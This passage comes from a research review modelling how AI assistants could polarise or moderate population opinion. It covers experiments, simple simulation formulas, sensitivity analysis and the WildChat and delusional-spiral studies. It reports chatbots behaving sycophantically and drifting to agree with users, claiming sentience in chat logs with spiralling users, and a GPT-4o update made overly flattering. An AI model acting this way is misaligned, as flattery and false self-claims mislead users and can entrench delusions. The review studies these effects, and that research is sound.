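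A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically but none about the sequences. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise alone did not make people do worse than with the default chatbot. This agrees with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which the choice of facts moved people and the validation did not.

People became more confident in whatever they believed after talking to the default chatbot, so its push is positive here. The push can't be converted into a value for p, because confidence in one guess among many has no natural neutral point. The experiment also had no group that played without a chatbot, so some of the 5.4 points may come from thinking about the puzzle for longer. Certainty is not enough on its own to measure harm, since the most informative chatbot (first row) produced by far the largest fall in confidence.

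### Chatbots that give way

In the minimal model, the assistant's reply is always k times the user's position, but in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), the reply changes during the conversation. In the study, 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement written by a language model, and the others debated with a chatbot that had a stance of its own. People's opinions barely changed, so p was close to zero. The chatbot's stance moved much further, towards that of the person it was debating.

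Suppose a user at 0.5 talks to a chatbot that starts by arguing for −0.5, so k is −1. With b at 0.1, the net push p is −0.2. If the chatbot shifts to neutral, k is 0 and p is −0.1, and if it ends up agreeing with the user, k is 1 and p is 0. An assistant that starts as a moderating influence can therefore stop being one within a single conversation. The experiment also suggests that b is small on controversial topics, since a chatbot with a different opinion hardly moved anybody.

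When the researchers gave the chatbot personal details about some participants, both sides moved more. Either side's stance was most likely to change when participants told personal stories. Personalization thus seems to raise b, which makes the assistant more influential, and to bring k closer to 1, which leaves the assistant less to contradict. The net effect could be to raise or lower p.

Scoring only a model's first reply, as in the comparison of 54 models, would miss this drift. In the decision experiment, the baseline chatbot's preference for supporting arguments was 23 percentage points in its first replies to the standard messages and 29 points over whole conversations. The more sycophantic version's preference fell from 66 points to 59. Participants' own messages influence the figures for whole conversations, so these results are weak evidence that chatbots generally become more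 agreeable as a conversation continues.

### A personal chatbot among other people

Participants in the experiments above had no contact with one another. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, put 1,265 people into live groups of 10 to 28 around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale, gave a reason, read other responses and rated the statement again. In the control condition, they read responses from three other people. In the treatment condition, they read responses from two other people and one from a chatbot assigned to them personally.

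The chatbot was built to be accurate rather than agreeable. The researchers told it whether the statement was true, and it drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles from left, right and centre. It adapted its style and choice of news sources to the participant, but not its conclusion. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), participants moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the chatbot and 0.10 points without it. If people began about two points from the truth, the chatbot closed an extra eighth of that distance. Since everyone moved towards the same answer, this amounts to a p of roughly −0.12 for the gap between people who disagreed.

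The chatbot also replaced one of the three other people, so the experiment measures the combined effect of an assistant's advice and a third less contact with peers, not how much each contributed. Larger displacement of this kind is why even an assistant that only echoes its user has an effect in the minimal model.

After each round, participants chose three of six sources to follow. About 70 per cent followed the chatbot at least once, and more than half of these followed it in all three rounds. The people whom participants followed were on average 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 in the control condition, even after the researchers left out the most accurate source each person followed. Proma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an assistant can reshape a social network. But part of the difference may arise because every participant in the treatment condition had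 a chatbot, which could have made the people available to follow more accurate.

A sycophantic assistant could have the reverse effect if people prefer friends who agree with their assistant. Users would choose friends who share the views it had strengthened, which would raise homophily and weaken the influence of groups on each other. Nobody in this experiment had such an assistant, and an accurate chatbot gives everyone a reason to converge on the same sources.

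### What a single session cannot tell

All of these estimates come from sessions of an hour or less, and most come from conversations of a few minutes. They are also imprecise. The decision experiment's estimate of p has an uncertainty of about ±0.07, even with more than 10,000 decisions in the baseline comparison. In the minimal model, a p of 0.02 was enough to move a whole population to one extreme. To distinguish 0.02 from zero, the experiment would have needed about 12 times as many decisions, or more than 120,000.

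The figures also don't show how long a shift lasts, because participants gave their final answers within minutes of the chat, when the arguments were fresh. If half of a shift disappears within a week, a model with weekly steps needs half the measured p. The condition p = c is meaningful only if p and the peer pull c refer to the same period, but an experiment gives p per conversation about one topic, while c might describe a month of contact with friends. Somebody who asks an assistant about immigration twice a year but hears about it from colleagues every day has a far smaller p per month than the experimental figure suggests.

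The effect of repeated conversations is just as uncertain, because the same single-session result could lead to very different outcomes over many sessions. The minimal model assumes that every conversation makes a person more extreme by the same fraction, p. If p is 0.07, a person would be 7.6 times as extreme after 30 conversations, unless they reached the end of the scale first. But the first conversation may use up the best arguments. If each later one had half the effect of the one before, the same person would end up only 15 per cent more extreme, however many conversations followed.

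Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to testing repetition, since their participants talked to a chatbot about several tasks in a row. The chat reduced the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, which is not a significant difference. People did not learn to resist or trust the chatbot more over the hour. However, each conversation was about a new problem, so the study did not test the effect of repeated conversations on the same subject.

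People who use assistants often may also differ from those who don't. In the decision experiment, participants who used AI tools at least weekly were moderated more than the others. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people with a more favourable attitude to AI became surer that they were in the right after sycophantic replies, by about 0.31 points for each point of attitude. An average p for all participants would therefore be too low for AI enthusiasts in the preprint's setting and too high in the decision experiment's setting for frequent users, who have the most conversations.

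Peer contact could also change over time, and only the experiment on personal conflicts provides a hint of how. Its participants became less willing to repair the relationship and more willing to return to the chatbot, each by about half a point. If they acted on these intentions, they would have more conversations with the chatbot and less contact with at least one other person, so p would rise and c would fall. However, the study measured intentions within a single session, and people sometimes apologize after saying they won't.

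## Which parameters decide the outcome

An experiment measures the net push only over the minutes around one conversation. Over months, its effect on a population also depends on how quickly people drift back to their old opinions, how many people use assistants, and which people do. Small changes to the minimal model can represent all three. As before, these extensions are original illustrations with arbitrary numbers.

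### Opinions that spring back

Suppose that people partly return to the opinion they started with, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. In each step, a person closes a fraction r of the gap to that opinion (the baseline pull), so that

new x = x + px + c(average − x) + r(original x − x)

If p is below r, the shared lean settles at r/(r − p) times its starting value. If p is below r + c, the spread settles at r/(r + c − p) times its starting value. Adding baseline pull therefore prevents a small positive push from carrying everyone to an extreme.

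The table uses r = 0.05 and c = 0.05. Its figures are multiples of the starting values and hold only while nobody reaches the end of the scale.

| p | Lean after 10 steps | Lean after 100 steps | Final lean | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.04 | 1.38 | 3.54 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.045 | 1.44 | 4.55 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 1.63 | 11.2 | no limit | 1.25 |

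Raising p from 0.04 to 0.045 doubles the forecast for the lean, and the decision experiment's estimate of p has a margin of error about 14 times as large as that difference. The same change raises the spread by only 9 per cent, because peer pull also holds the spread down. Early data don't improve the forecast for the lean much either. After ten steps, the lean in the last three rows is between 1.38 and 1.63 times its starting value, although it is heading for 5 times that value in one of these populations and has no limit in another.

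The baseline pull, r, measures how long opinion changes last. With r at 0.05 and no other influence, half of a shift disappears in 13.5 steps. The threshold p = r therefore means that the lean grows without limit if people have more than about 0.69/p conversations about the topic in the time half of a shift takes to fade. That is about ten conversations if p is 0.07 per conversation, and about 35 if p is 0.02.

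Few studies follow people for longer than one session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Repeated exposure changed participants' views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. The effects of repetition may therefore add up, at least for opinions about the AI itself. But the topic changed every day and the last measurements came straight after the fifth session, so the trial does not show how quickly such changes fade. The study also found that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people are to seek it from others, in which case c would not stay constant.

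*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which Conlon and Schwardmann cite, reports lasting changes of opinion, which would suggest a small r. However, those conversations reduced beliefs, and the effect of validation may wear off at a different rate.

The formula also assumes that the original opinion never moves. If people gradually forget where they started, their baseline moves towards their current opinion. Suppose it moves 1 per cent of the way in each step. At p = 0.04, the lean then eventually grows by about 1.2 per cent a step instead of settling at five times its starting value. If the baseline moves at all, the lean keeps growing for any positive p, so baseline pull limits the drift only if people stay attached to a fixed opinion.

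### When only some people use an assistant

Now remove the baseline pull again, and suppose that only some people use an assistant while everybody mixes with everybody else. If a is the share of users, the lean eventually grows in each step by the fraction

½[p − c + √((p − c)² + 4apc)]

The table gives this growth rate at c = 0.05.

| Share of people using an assistant | Growth at p = 0.02 | Growth at p = 0.06 |
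|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

At p = 0.06, if one fifth of the population uses an assistant, the average lean eventually grows by 3 per cent a step, half the rate under universal use. It grows by only 1.2 per cent in the first step, a fifth of the universal rate. Growth then speeds up because users develop a stronger lean than everyone else, and the stronger their lean, the more each conversation adds to it. Eventually, their lean is four times as strong as that of non-users, whose own lean also grows by 3 per cent a step although they never talk to an assistant. At p = 0.02, peer influence keeps users closer to non-users, so growth stays closer to proportional to the share of users.

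With baseline pull, the share of people who use assistants also has a threshold. At p = 0.06 and r = c = 0.05, the lean settles at 1.9 times its starting value if 20 per cent of people use assistants, 7 times if 50 per cent do and 19 times if 60 per cent do. Above two-thirds, the lean grows until people reach the end of the scale. A population could therefore look stable for years while use of assistants spreads, then drift quickly after a small further increase in use.

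In Rodrigo's simulations, everyone who consults the AI oracle gets the same reply. Giving some people access tended to bring average opinion closer to the truth, but the size of the share with access made little further difference to accuracy. Partial access did not guarantee agreement, because people without access could remain in a distant cluster that nobody else influenced.

### Who the users are

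Rodrigo assigned access at random, whereas real people decide whether to use an assistant. Suppose two of the six people in the minimal model, who are at −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, use an assistant with a p of 0.06. The average p over all six is 0.02 whichever two use it, but the effect of the first step, before any peer pull, varies widely depending on which two do.

| People who use the assistant | Change in shared lean | Change in spread |
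|---|---|---|
| The two nearest neutral (−0.1 and 0.3) | +2% | +0.4% |
| The furthest out on each side (−0.5 and 0.7) | +2% | +3.9% |
| The two furthest right (0.5 and 0.7) | +12% | +3.3% |
| The two furthest left (−0.5 and −0.3) | −8% | +2.3% |

If people with strong views seek agreement most often, the spread grows almost nine times as fast as when moderates are the users. If one side uses assistants more, the population drifts towards that side, even if the assistants treat both sides alike.

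People may also differ in how strongly a conversation affects them. With r = c = 0.05, the lean settles at 1.67 times its starting value if everyone has p = 0.02. If half of the people have p = 0.04 and the rest have p = 0, it settles at 2 times. If half have p = 0.06 and the rest have p = −0.02, because the assistant moderates them, it settles at 5 times. All three populations have an average p of 0.02, so a forecast based on an experiment that reports only the average effect could understate the final lean by a factor of three.

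Evidence on who uses assistants for their opinions is indirect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, but this covers every kind of use. The paper's experiment is more informative. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather talk to the AI about this task or about a later one, and the researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of people. Participants wanted the AI more often for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often for moral ones. They did not prefer it where it pushed people apart, and if anything it moderated them more on the tasks for which they wanted it.

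This counts against the worry that people turn to assistants mainly for agreement. However, people were asked only which task to discuss, not whether to use an AI at all, and no task involved a belief that defines someone politically. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who named flattery or sycophancy as a major concern about AI responded to the chatbot much as others did. This fits poorly with the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which informed users discount agreement because they know about sycophancy, although people can be concerned about sycophancy in general without suspecting a particular reply.

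### Changing one parameter or all of them

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results depend on its parameters. The simplest method is to choose starting values and change one parameter at a time. The table shows the results of doing this in the model with baseline pull, starting from p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and r = 0.05, and then of making all three changes together. The figures are again multiples of the starting lean and spread, and don't account for the ends of the scale.

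| Change | Final lean | Final spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| p doubled to 0.04 | 5 | 0.83 |
| c halved to 0.025 | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| r halved to 0.025 | 5 | 0.45 |
| All three | no limit | 2.5 |

No single change makes the lean grow without limit or the spread exceed its starting value. Together the changes do both, because p then exceeds both r and c. The effect of halving r also depends on the other parameters. Halving r alone narrows the spread, because peers outweigh the assistant and people less attached to their old opinions move closer together. Once p exceeds c, the assistant outweighs the peers, and halving r widens the spread.

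A global sensitivity analysis varies all parameters at once, usually by drawing many random combinations from their plausible ranges. The researcher can then calculate how much of the variation in results comes from each parameter alone and how much from interactions between them. Suppose p lies between 0.015 and 0.045 and r between 0.035 and 0.065, with every value in each range equally likely. If the researcher starts from the middle of both ranges and changes one parameter at a time, the lean never rises above 10 times its starting value. But if both vary, p exceeds r in one combination in 18, and the lean then grows without limit.

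The same problem can arise in published models. Chandra and colleagues write that their qualitative results "do not depend strongly" on the settings they chose arbitrarily, meaning that other settings change the rate of delusional spirals but not which conditions are worse. Whether a false belief can sustain itself depends more on the settings. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, a false belief can still sustain itself if each piece of evidence supports the truth three times in four instead of three times in five, or if the user receives one independent piece of news per reply. With both changes, the threshold sycophancy rate rises to two-thirds, so the false belief eventually collapses.

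Rodrigo tried four confidence distances in his early simulations but fixed the distance at 0.08 in later ones. He chose 0.08 because it was in a "Goldilocks Zone" where the population neither always converged nor always split. That is a sensible place to look for the oracle's effects, but the later results therefore describe a population chosen for being near the boundary between those two outcomes.

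Törnberg and colleagues ran the most thorough analysis, simulating all 189 combinations of nine values for users' sensitivity to political fit, seven for how fast assistants learn and three for regularization, with 100 runs each. The boundary between drift and no drift depends on the ratio of regularization to learning speed, so it matters that they varied these together. Without regularization, faster learning speeds up the drift but hardly affects whether it occurs. The researchers caution that their boundary applies to runs of 100 steps on a coarse grid. Near the benchmark, for example, the grid includes sensitivities of 2 and 3 but nothing in between, and two of their four estimates of sensitivity from human choices are just above 2. The grid also leaves out users' habit of returning to the same assistant, which they tested only in selected scenarios.

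Grisold and Schneider varied the assistant's stance and its information about the user together, and found that this information matters when the assistant takes a side. Testing it only with a neutral assistant would have missed this effect. They kept other settings fixed, including the length of a simulated person's memory, which determines how long an argument can keep influencing that person. Real people may also respond less to personalization. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and co-authors in which personalization had only a small effect compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy.

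### The deciding parameter in each model

In many of the models, the outcome depends on whether a process that amplifies opinions outweighs one that restores them. These are p and r in the minimal model with baseline pull. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, they are feedback and the fading of conviction, and in the lock-in model, repeated evidence and new evidence. Predicting the outcome requires measuring both. The table lists the deciding parameter in each of the main models and whether researchers measured it. Some have no threshold, so the last two columns compare low and high values or two different designs.

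| Model | Deciding parameter | Measured or assumed | Outcome in one case | Outcome in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and Krause | Confidence distance | Assumed | Small: several clusters | Large: one shared opinion |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Bias in weighing evidence, relative to 2/(h + 1) | Assumed | Below: everyone at neutral | Above: two lasting camps |
| Baumann and colleagues | Influence × contacts × controversialness | Assumed | Below about 1: everyone at neutral | Above: one side wins, or temporary camps form |
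| Batista and Griffiths | Source of the assistant's examples | Varied in an experiment | Real process: users approach the truth | User's own guess: users become surer but no more accurate |
| Chandra and colleagues | Sycophancy rate | Rough outside estimate of 50 to 70 per cent, with assumed evidence strength | Below 1/6: false beliefs eventually fade | Above 1/6: false beliefs can last |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Feedback, relative to the fading of conviction | Assumed | Weak: users return to even odds | Strong: two stable convictions |
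| *Teacher Knows It Best* | Feedback minus teachers' pull, relative to people's own drift | Assumed | Weak: beliefs shift gradually | Strong: a false belief can persist until teachers tip it |
| Rodrigo | Whether people always heed the oracle | Assumed | Always: one shared opinion | Only when it is close to their own view: usually several clusters |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Attachment to original opinions | Assumed, although they estimated the AI's edits from real posts | Strong: small shift | Weak: shift several times the bias of one edit |
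| Törnberg and colleagues | Users' sensitivity to political fit | Inferred from human choices and an assumed political distance | Below about 2.9 at benchmark values: assistants become alike | Above: assistants drift apart |
| Qiu and colleagues | Number of people × mutual trust | Assumed | Below 1: people learn the truth | Above 1: early errors lock in |
| *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* | Majority's share of training weight | Assumed | Up to 80 per cent, for a two-thirds majority: the AI may help or harm | Above 80 per cent: it always harms learning |
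| Wu and colleagues | Reliance on predictions | Assumed | Low: disagreement remains | Near total: consensus |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Assistant's learning speed | Assumed | Slow: users lag far behind social change | Fast: users lag less |
| Grisold and Schneider | Assistant's stance, combined with the user's profile | Set by instructions to simulated people | Neutral: profile makes no significant difference | Agreeing or disagreeing: profile increases the shift |
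| Cau and colleagues | Language model that plays the people | Chosen by the researchers | Gemma 3: opinions hardly change | Llama 3.2: opinions shift towards agreement |

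## Why the models are hard to check against real data

Researchers have assumed values for most of the parameters that determine the results, and nobody has shown that any of these models correctly forecast the opinions of a real population of assistant users. Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means estimating plausible parameter values from data, from validation, which means testing the model's predictions. Many models of opinion dynamics are neither calibrated nor validated. They are meant only to show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern such as polarization.

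### Different rules, same opinions

Very different rules can produce the same opinions. For example, suppose two populations follow the minimal model with a baseline pull of 0.05, on an issue where opinion is evenly balanced. In one, people use an assistant with a net push of 0.02 and the peer pull is 0.05. In the other, nobody uses an assistant and the peer pull is 0.03. When the average opinion is neutral, only the difference between peer pull and net push matters, so each person in one population has the same opinion at every step as their counterpart in the other. Even survey data that followed each individual for years could not be used to distinguish the two populations.

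On an issue where the population leans to one side, the shared lean would grow to 1.67 times its starting value with the assistant and stay constant without it. A separate measurement of how much people influence each other would also distinguish the two cases, but panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, typically don't record whom those people talk to.

A good fit to data is only weak evidence for the rule a model assumes, because different rules can produce similar results. Starnini and colleagues give examples from the older literature. The noisy voter model, in which people copy others and occasionally change their minds at random, has the same rates of change as a model of ant colonies and financial markets. One study reproduced the distribution of county vote shares in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 with a voter model, and another explained similar data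 by combining outside influence with contagion between voters.

### Steps and scales

A model's steps have no fixed length in days. With a net push of 0.02 and no baseline pull, the shared lean doubles in 35 steps, which is five weeks if a step is a day and almost three years if it is a month. If a survey doesn't find the predicted change, the reason could always be that too few steps have passed.

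Measuring how fast opinion changes fade would show how much real time one simulation step represents. At a baseline pull of 0.05, half of a shift disappears after 13.5 steps. If this took four weeks in real people, each step would last about two days. A push of 0.07 per conversation would then average about 0.005 per step for somebody who discusses the topic with an assistant once a month.

Survey scales cause a different problem, because the models need a neutral point and respondents may not put it where the modeller does. According to Starnini and colleagues, many people treat 5 as the middle of a scale from 1 to 10, although the true midpoint is 5.5. If everyone in a perfectly neutral population answered 5, their average would be −0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. In a model with a net push of 0.02 and no baseline pull, this rounding error would move the whole population to the negative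 extreme in about 111 steps.

Coarse scales also hide gradual change. On a five-point scale, a person whose belief is at 0.5 ticks "agree" until it passes 0.75, which takes 21 steps if the belief grows by 2 per cent a step. People who are 99 per cent sure and people who are 99.99 per cent sure both give the top answer, although some models treat the difference between them as large.

### No untouched population

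Ideally, researchers would compare a population that uses assistants with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The other half is a poor comparison group because non-users talk to users and differ from them in other ways. Some surveys find lower use among older people, for example.

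Comparing users with non-users can be misleading because assistants can substantially affect non-users through their peers. Suppose a fifth of people use an assistant with a net push of 0.06, the peer pull is 0.05, and everyone starts with the same slight lean. After 50 steps, the lean is 6.8 times its starting value among users and twice its starting value among non-users. A researcher who treated non-users as unaffected would underestimate the effect on users by about a sixth and miss the doubling among non-users.

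People also choose whether to use assistants, and what for. Suppose assistants have no effect on anyone's opinions. Half of the population is 0.6 from neutral, and half of that group uses an assistant. The other half is 0.3 from neutral, and a fifth of that group uses one. Users will then be 0.51 from neutral on average and non-users 0.42. A survey would correctly show that assistant users hold stronger opinions, even though assistants did not cause the difference.

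The companies that run the assistants hold most of the records that could help. They publish some aggregate figures, such as an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations are "affective", meaning that people seek things like emotional support or companionship. That figure doesn't measure whose opinions changed. Researchers outside the companies rely on volunteers who hand over their conversations or on third-party websites that record them. Even complete logs would not show what users believe when they aren't typing or what their friends say to them, and the models need both.

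### The record before chatbots

Opinion dynamics had a validation problem long before chatbots. Starnini and colleagues, citing a 2017 survey of social-influence models by Andreas Flache and co-authors, argue that models can inform social science or policy only if researchers have tested their assumptions and verified their predictions. The experiments Starnini and colleagues review leave several basic assumptions in doubt.

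Experiments have given conflicting results on bounded confidence, the rule that people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette (2015), people mostly kept their opinion after learning someone else's, and sometimes compromised or adopted the other opinion. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not on the distance between their opinions, which contradicts the rule. A 2021 experiment on wealth redistribution supports it, since people shifted their opinions toward those of people they felt close to.

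There is also little evidence that people move away from opinions they dislike. Takács and co-authors (2016) found that people moved towards another person's opinion more often than away from it, and that neither disagreement nor dislike reliably pushed them away. A 2024 follow-up found weak signs of repulsion, but only where strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

Models in which AI assistants radicalize users require directional updating, which has somewhat better support. In an experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013), the exchange of arguments could explain polarization without any repulsion, apparently because people preferred to pick up arguments for the side they already leaned towards. An assistant that supplies such arguments on request would fit this pattern, but one that agrees without giving any arguments would not.

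Laboratory results may not carry over to a platform. In 2020, researchers changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the US presidential election. Showing people less content from like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarized, and neither did removing reshared posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, had special measures against misinformation in place at the time, so the results may not hold in an ordinary year. Comparing individual users also does not capture how changing a feed changes what users pass on to one another.

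Surveys of whole populations are a demanding test, and few models have been checked against them. Gestefeld and co-authors (2022) found that opinion distributions in the European Social Survey vary less from year to year than between countries or topics, although panel surveys show that individuals change their minds frequently. The distributions often have five peaks: one in the centre, one at each extreme and one between the centre and each extreme. Full consensus and two extreme camps, the usual end points of the models, hardly ever occur. This stability is useful for detecting an effect of AI, because a sudden change would stand out. It also suggests that something like baseline pull is strong, or that individual changes tend to cancel out.

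By 2025 and 2026, researchers had begun to estimate some parameters they used to assume. Törnberg and colleagues inferred users' political sensitivity from their choices among real assistants, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how language models edit real posts, and experiments on people have estimated the net push. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted its model to chat logs, and Pohl and colleagues compared simulated people with 391 real ones. This work is mostly calibration, with each study estimating one component, and population forecasts still depend on other components that nobody has measured.

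### Did ChatGPT narrow what people talk about?

Qiu and colleagues, who also simulated lock-in, made the most ambitious attempt to find a population effect in usage data. They analysed WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and a website that gave access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 models. The collection covers about a year, but four months of GPT-4 data are missing. The researchers expected the feedback loop to make the ideas in people's messages less varied, especially after the site switched to a newer model version.

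The study first excluded 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as many others, since most came from software using the site as a free service. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, 5.4 million in all, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader topics nearer the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

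The diversity measure works on pairs of concepts. For each pair drawn at random from people's messages, the program finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both, and divides the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. If E is the average of this ratio and T is the number of concepts in the tree,

diversity = 1 − log E / log T

If every pair of concepts is unrelated, the only branch that contains both is the whole tree, so E and diversity are both 1. If every message mentions the same concept, E equals T and diversity is 0.

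The average is very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if 1 per cent of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, E is about 101 and diversity falls from 1 to 0.5. A single concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions is enough to cause this, so a prominent news story could sharply lower measured diversity even if people went on discussing everything else as before.

Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. Across all concepts, it fell for both. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. A feedback loop acting on the whole public would be expected to reduce diversity in both sets of conversations.

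The evidence from version switches is stronger. The researchers tested whether the trend in diversity changed slope on the day the site changed versions, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. They had enough data for three switches, and on their main measure the trend turned significantly downwards at all three. The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a change in slope, not a fall from one day to the next. The results for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo were less robust, as the change was not significant on four of the five alternative measures, and on one of those four diversity went up.

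The average user contributed only five conversations, so different people may have been using the site before and after a switch. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues followed 181 to 272 highly active users individually, depending on the measure, and controlled for time, language, conversation length and other factors. Users' diversity was lower after more version switches on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. The main measure just missed significance (p = 0.07, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if switches had no effect). The six measures use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

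Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They note that rival companies' launches did not coincide with the switches, but they accept that a method based on dates can mistake other events for the effect of a new version. A new version might also cause a drop without any feedback loop. For instance, it might decline more political questions or be better at routine tasks, and so attract a narrower range of requests. The analysis measured only people's messages, so it can't show that the assistants' replies narrowed first. It also assumes that the new versions had learned from people similar to WildChat's users, which only OpenAI could confirm.

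The study measures which subjects people raise, not which side they take, so it does not show whether opinions converge, even if the loop is real. If everyone began to argue only about abortion, the measure would fall sharply even if the population split into two camps.

### Nineteen people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has very long conversations, but from only 19 users. They account for 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 each. The researchers recruited them between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots. Some had already told their stories to the press.

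The team defined 28 categories of message and had a language model assign them. On 560 messages that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched one another's. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, and the chatbots claimed to be sentient in 21.2 per cent. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of users' messages.

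The 80 per cent of replies that contain flattery is not the sycophancy rate in the model by Chandra and colleagues, because a flattering reply can still be accurate. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so there are no ordinary users for comparison. If 80 per cent of the replies to people who never spiral also contain flattery, flattery alone does not explain who spirals. It is also unclear why conversations continue for much longer after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages could prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed could be more likely to send them.

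Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, regard clinical cases as the visible extreme of a continuous range of milder effects in the population. If they are right, counting severe cases could give early warning of a change in the population, but it would not identify the kind of change. Suppose conviction in odd beliefs follows a bell curve and one person in a thousand is beyond the clinical threshold. That number would double if everybody moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the threshold, or if the average stayed the same and the spread grew by 7 per cent. It would also double if a small vulnerable group got worse and nobody else changed, in which case the cases would not be the extreme of a wider effect. Pollak and colleagues offer no population data to decide between these possibilities.

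### Do chatbots steer people to the mainstream?

In a widely discussed analysis from March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* argued that chatbots draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion, whereas social media drives them to the fringes. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), he reasoned that social media companies profit from attention, while AI companies may have to answer for errors and have customers who want accurate information.

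According to a hostile critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users instead of analysing usage data. He gave half of the models beliefs taken from surveys and let the models discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's. A user at 0.8 who talked to a chatbot at 0.2 would end up at 0.68.

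Like any averaging rule, this formula can make users more extreme only if the chatbots' answers are more extreme than the users' own views. The direction of the result therefore depends entirely on where those answers lie, and the 20 per cent weight affects only its size. Rosen-Birch objects that the weight is arbitrary, because the persuasion study cited for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and that the analysis ignores sycophancy.

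The conclusion could still be right, since conversations with a typical chatbot drew real people closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment. Brady and Finkel dispute the conclusion in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, because a free assistant that depends on advertising makes money by capturing attention, as social media does. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the same company's assistant supports users' views in its advertising-funded and paid versions.

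The answer also depends on what chatbots replace. Kotran's case for moderation applies specifically to people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. People who use one instead of talking to friends lose a different influence, and the minimal model predicts that this will preserve disagreement. A study that recorded only the chatbot's answers couldn't tell these two groups apart.

### Tests that could tell the models apart

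A company could release a new version of its assistant to some towns a few months before others, choosing the order at random. Monthly surveys in all the towns would measure the average opinion and how widely opinions vary. A news event would affect towns with and without the new version, which removes the main weakness of the WildChat analysis. If the company also varied the share of people in each town who got the new version, the opinions of those who did not get it would show how much people influence each other.

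OpenAI came close to running an experiment in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and withdrew it within days. The rollback is useful because any effect of the update should begin with its release and stop growing after its withdrawal, whereas an unrelated trend would continue. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether users voiced stronger opinions during those days and whether they had returned to their earlier views some weeks later. A lasting shift would fit the model by Chandra and colleagues, while a shift that faded without new evidence would fit the model by Ghosh and colleagues with weak feedback.

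Public surveys would probably be too imprecise to detect the update's effect. Suppose the update raised the net push by 0.18, the difference between the two chatbots in the decision experiment, and 5 per cent of adults discussed immigration with ChatGPT once while the update was live. Average extremity on immigration would rise by 0.9 per cent. Two typical surveys of 2,000 people, one before and one during the update, could reliably detect only changes of about 4 per cent or more. Publicity about the update may also have made users warier, so the weeks after the rollback may not have been a return to normal.

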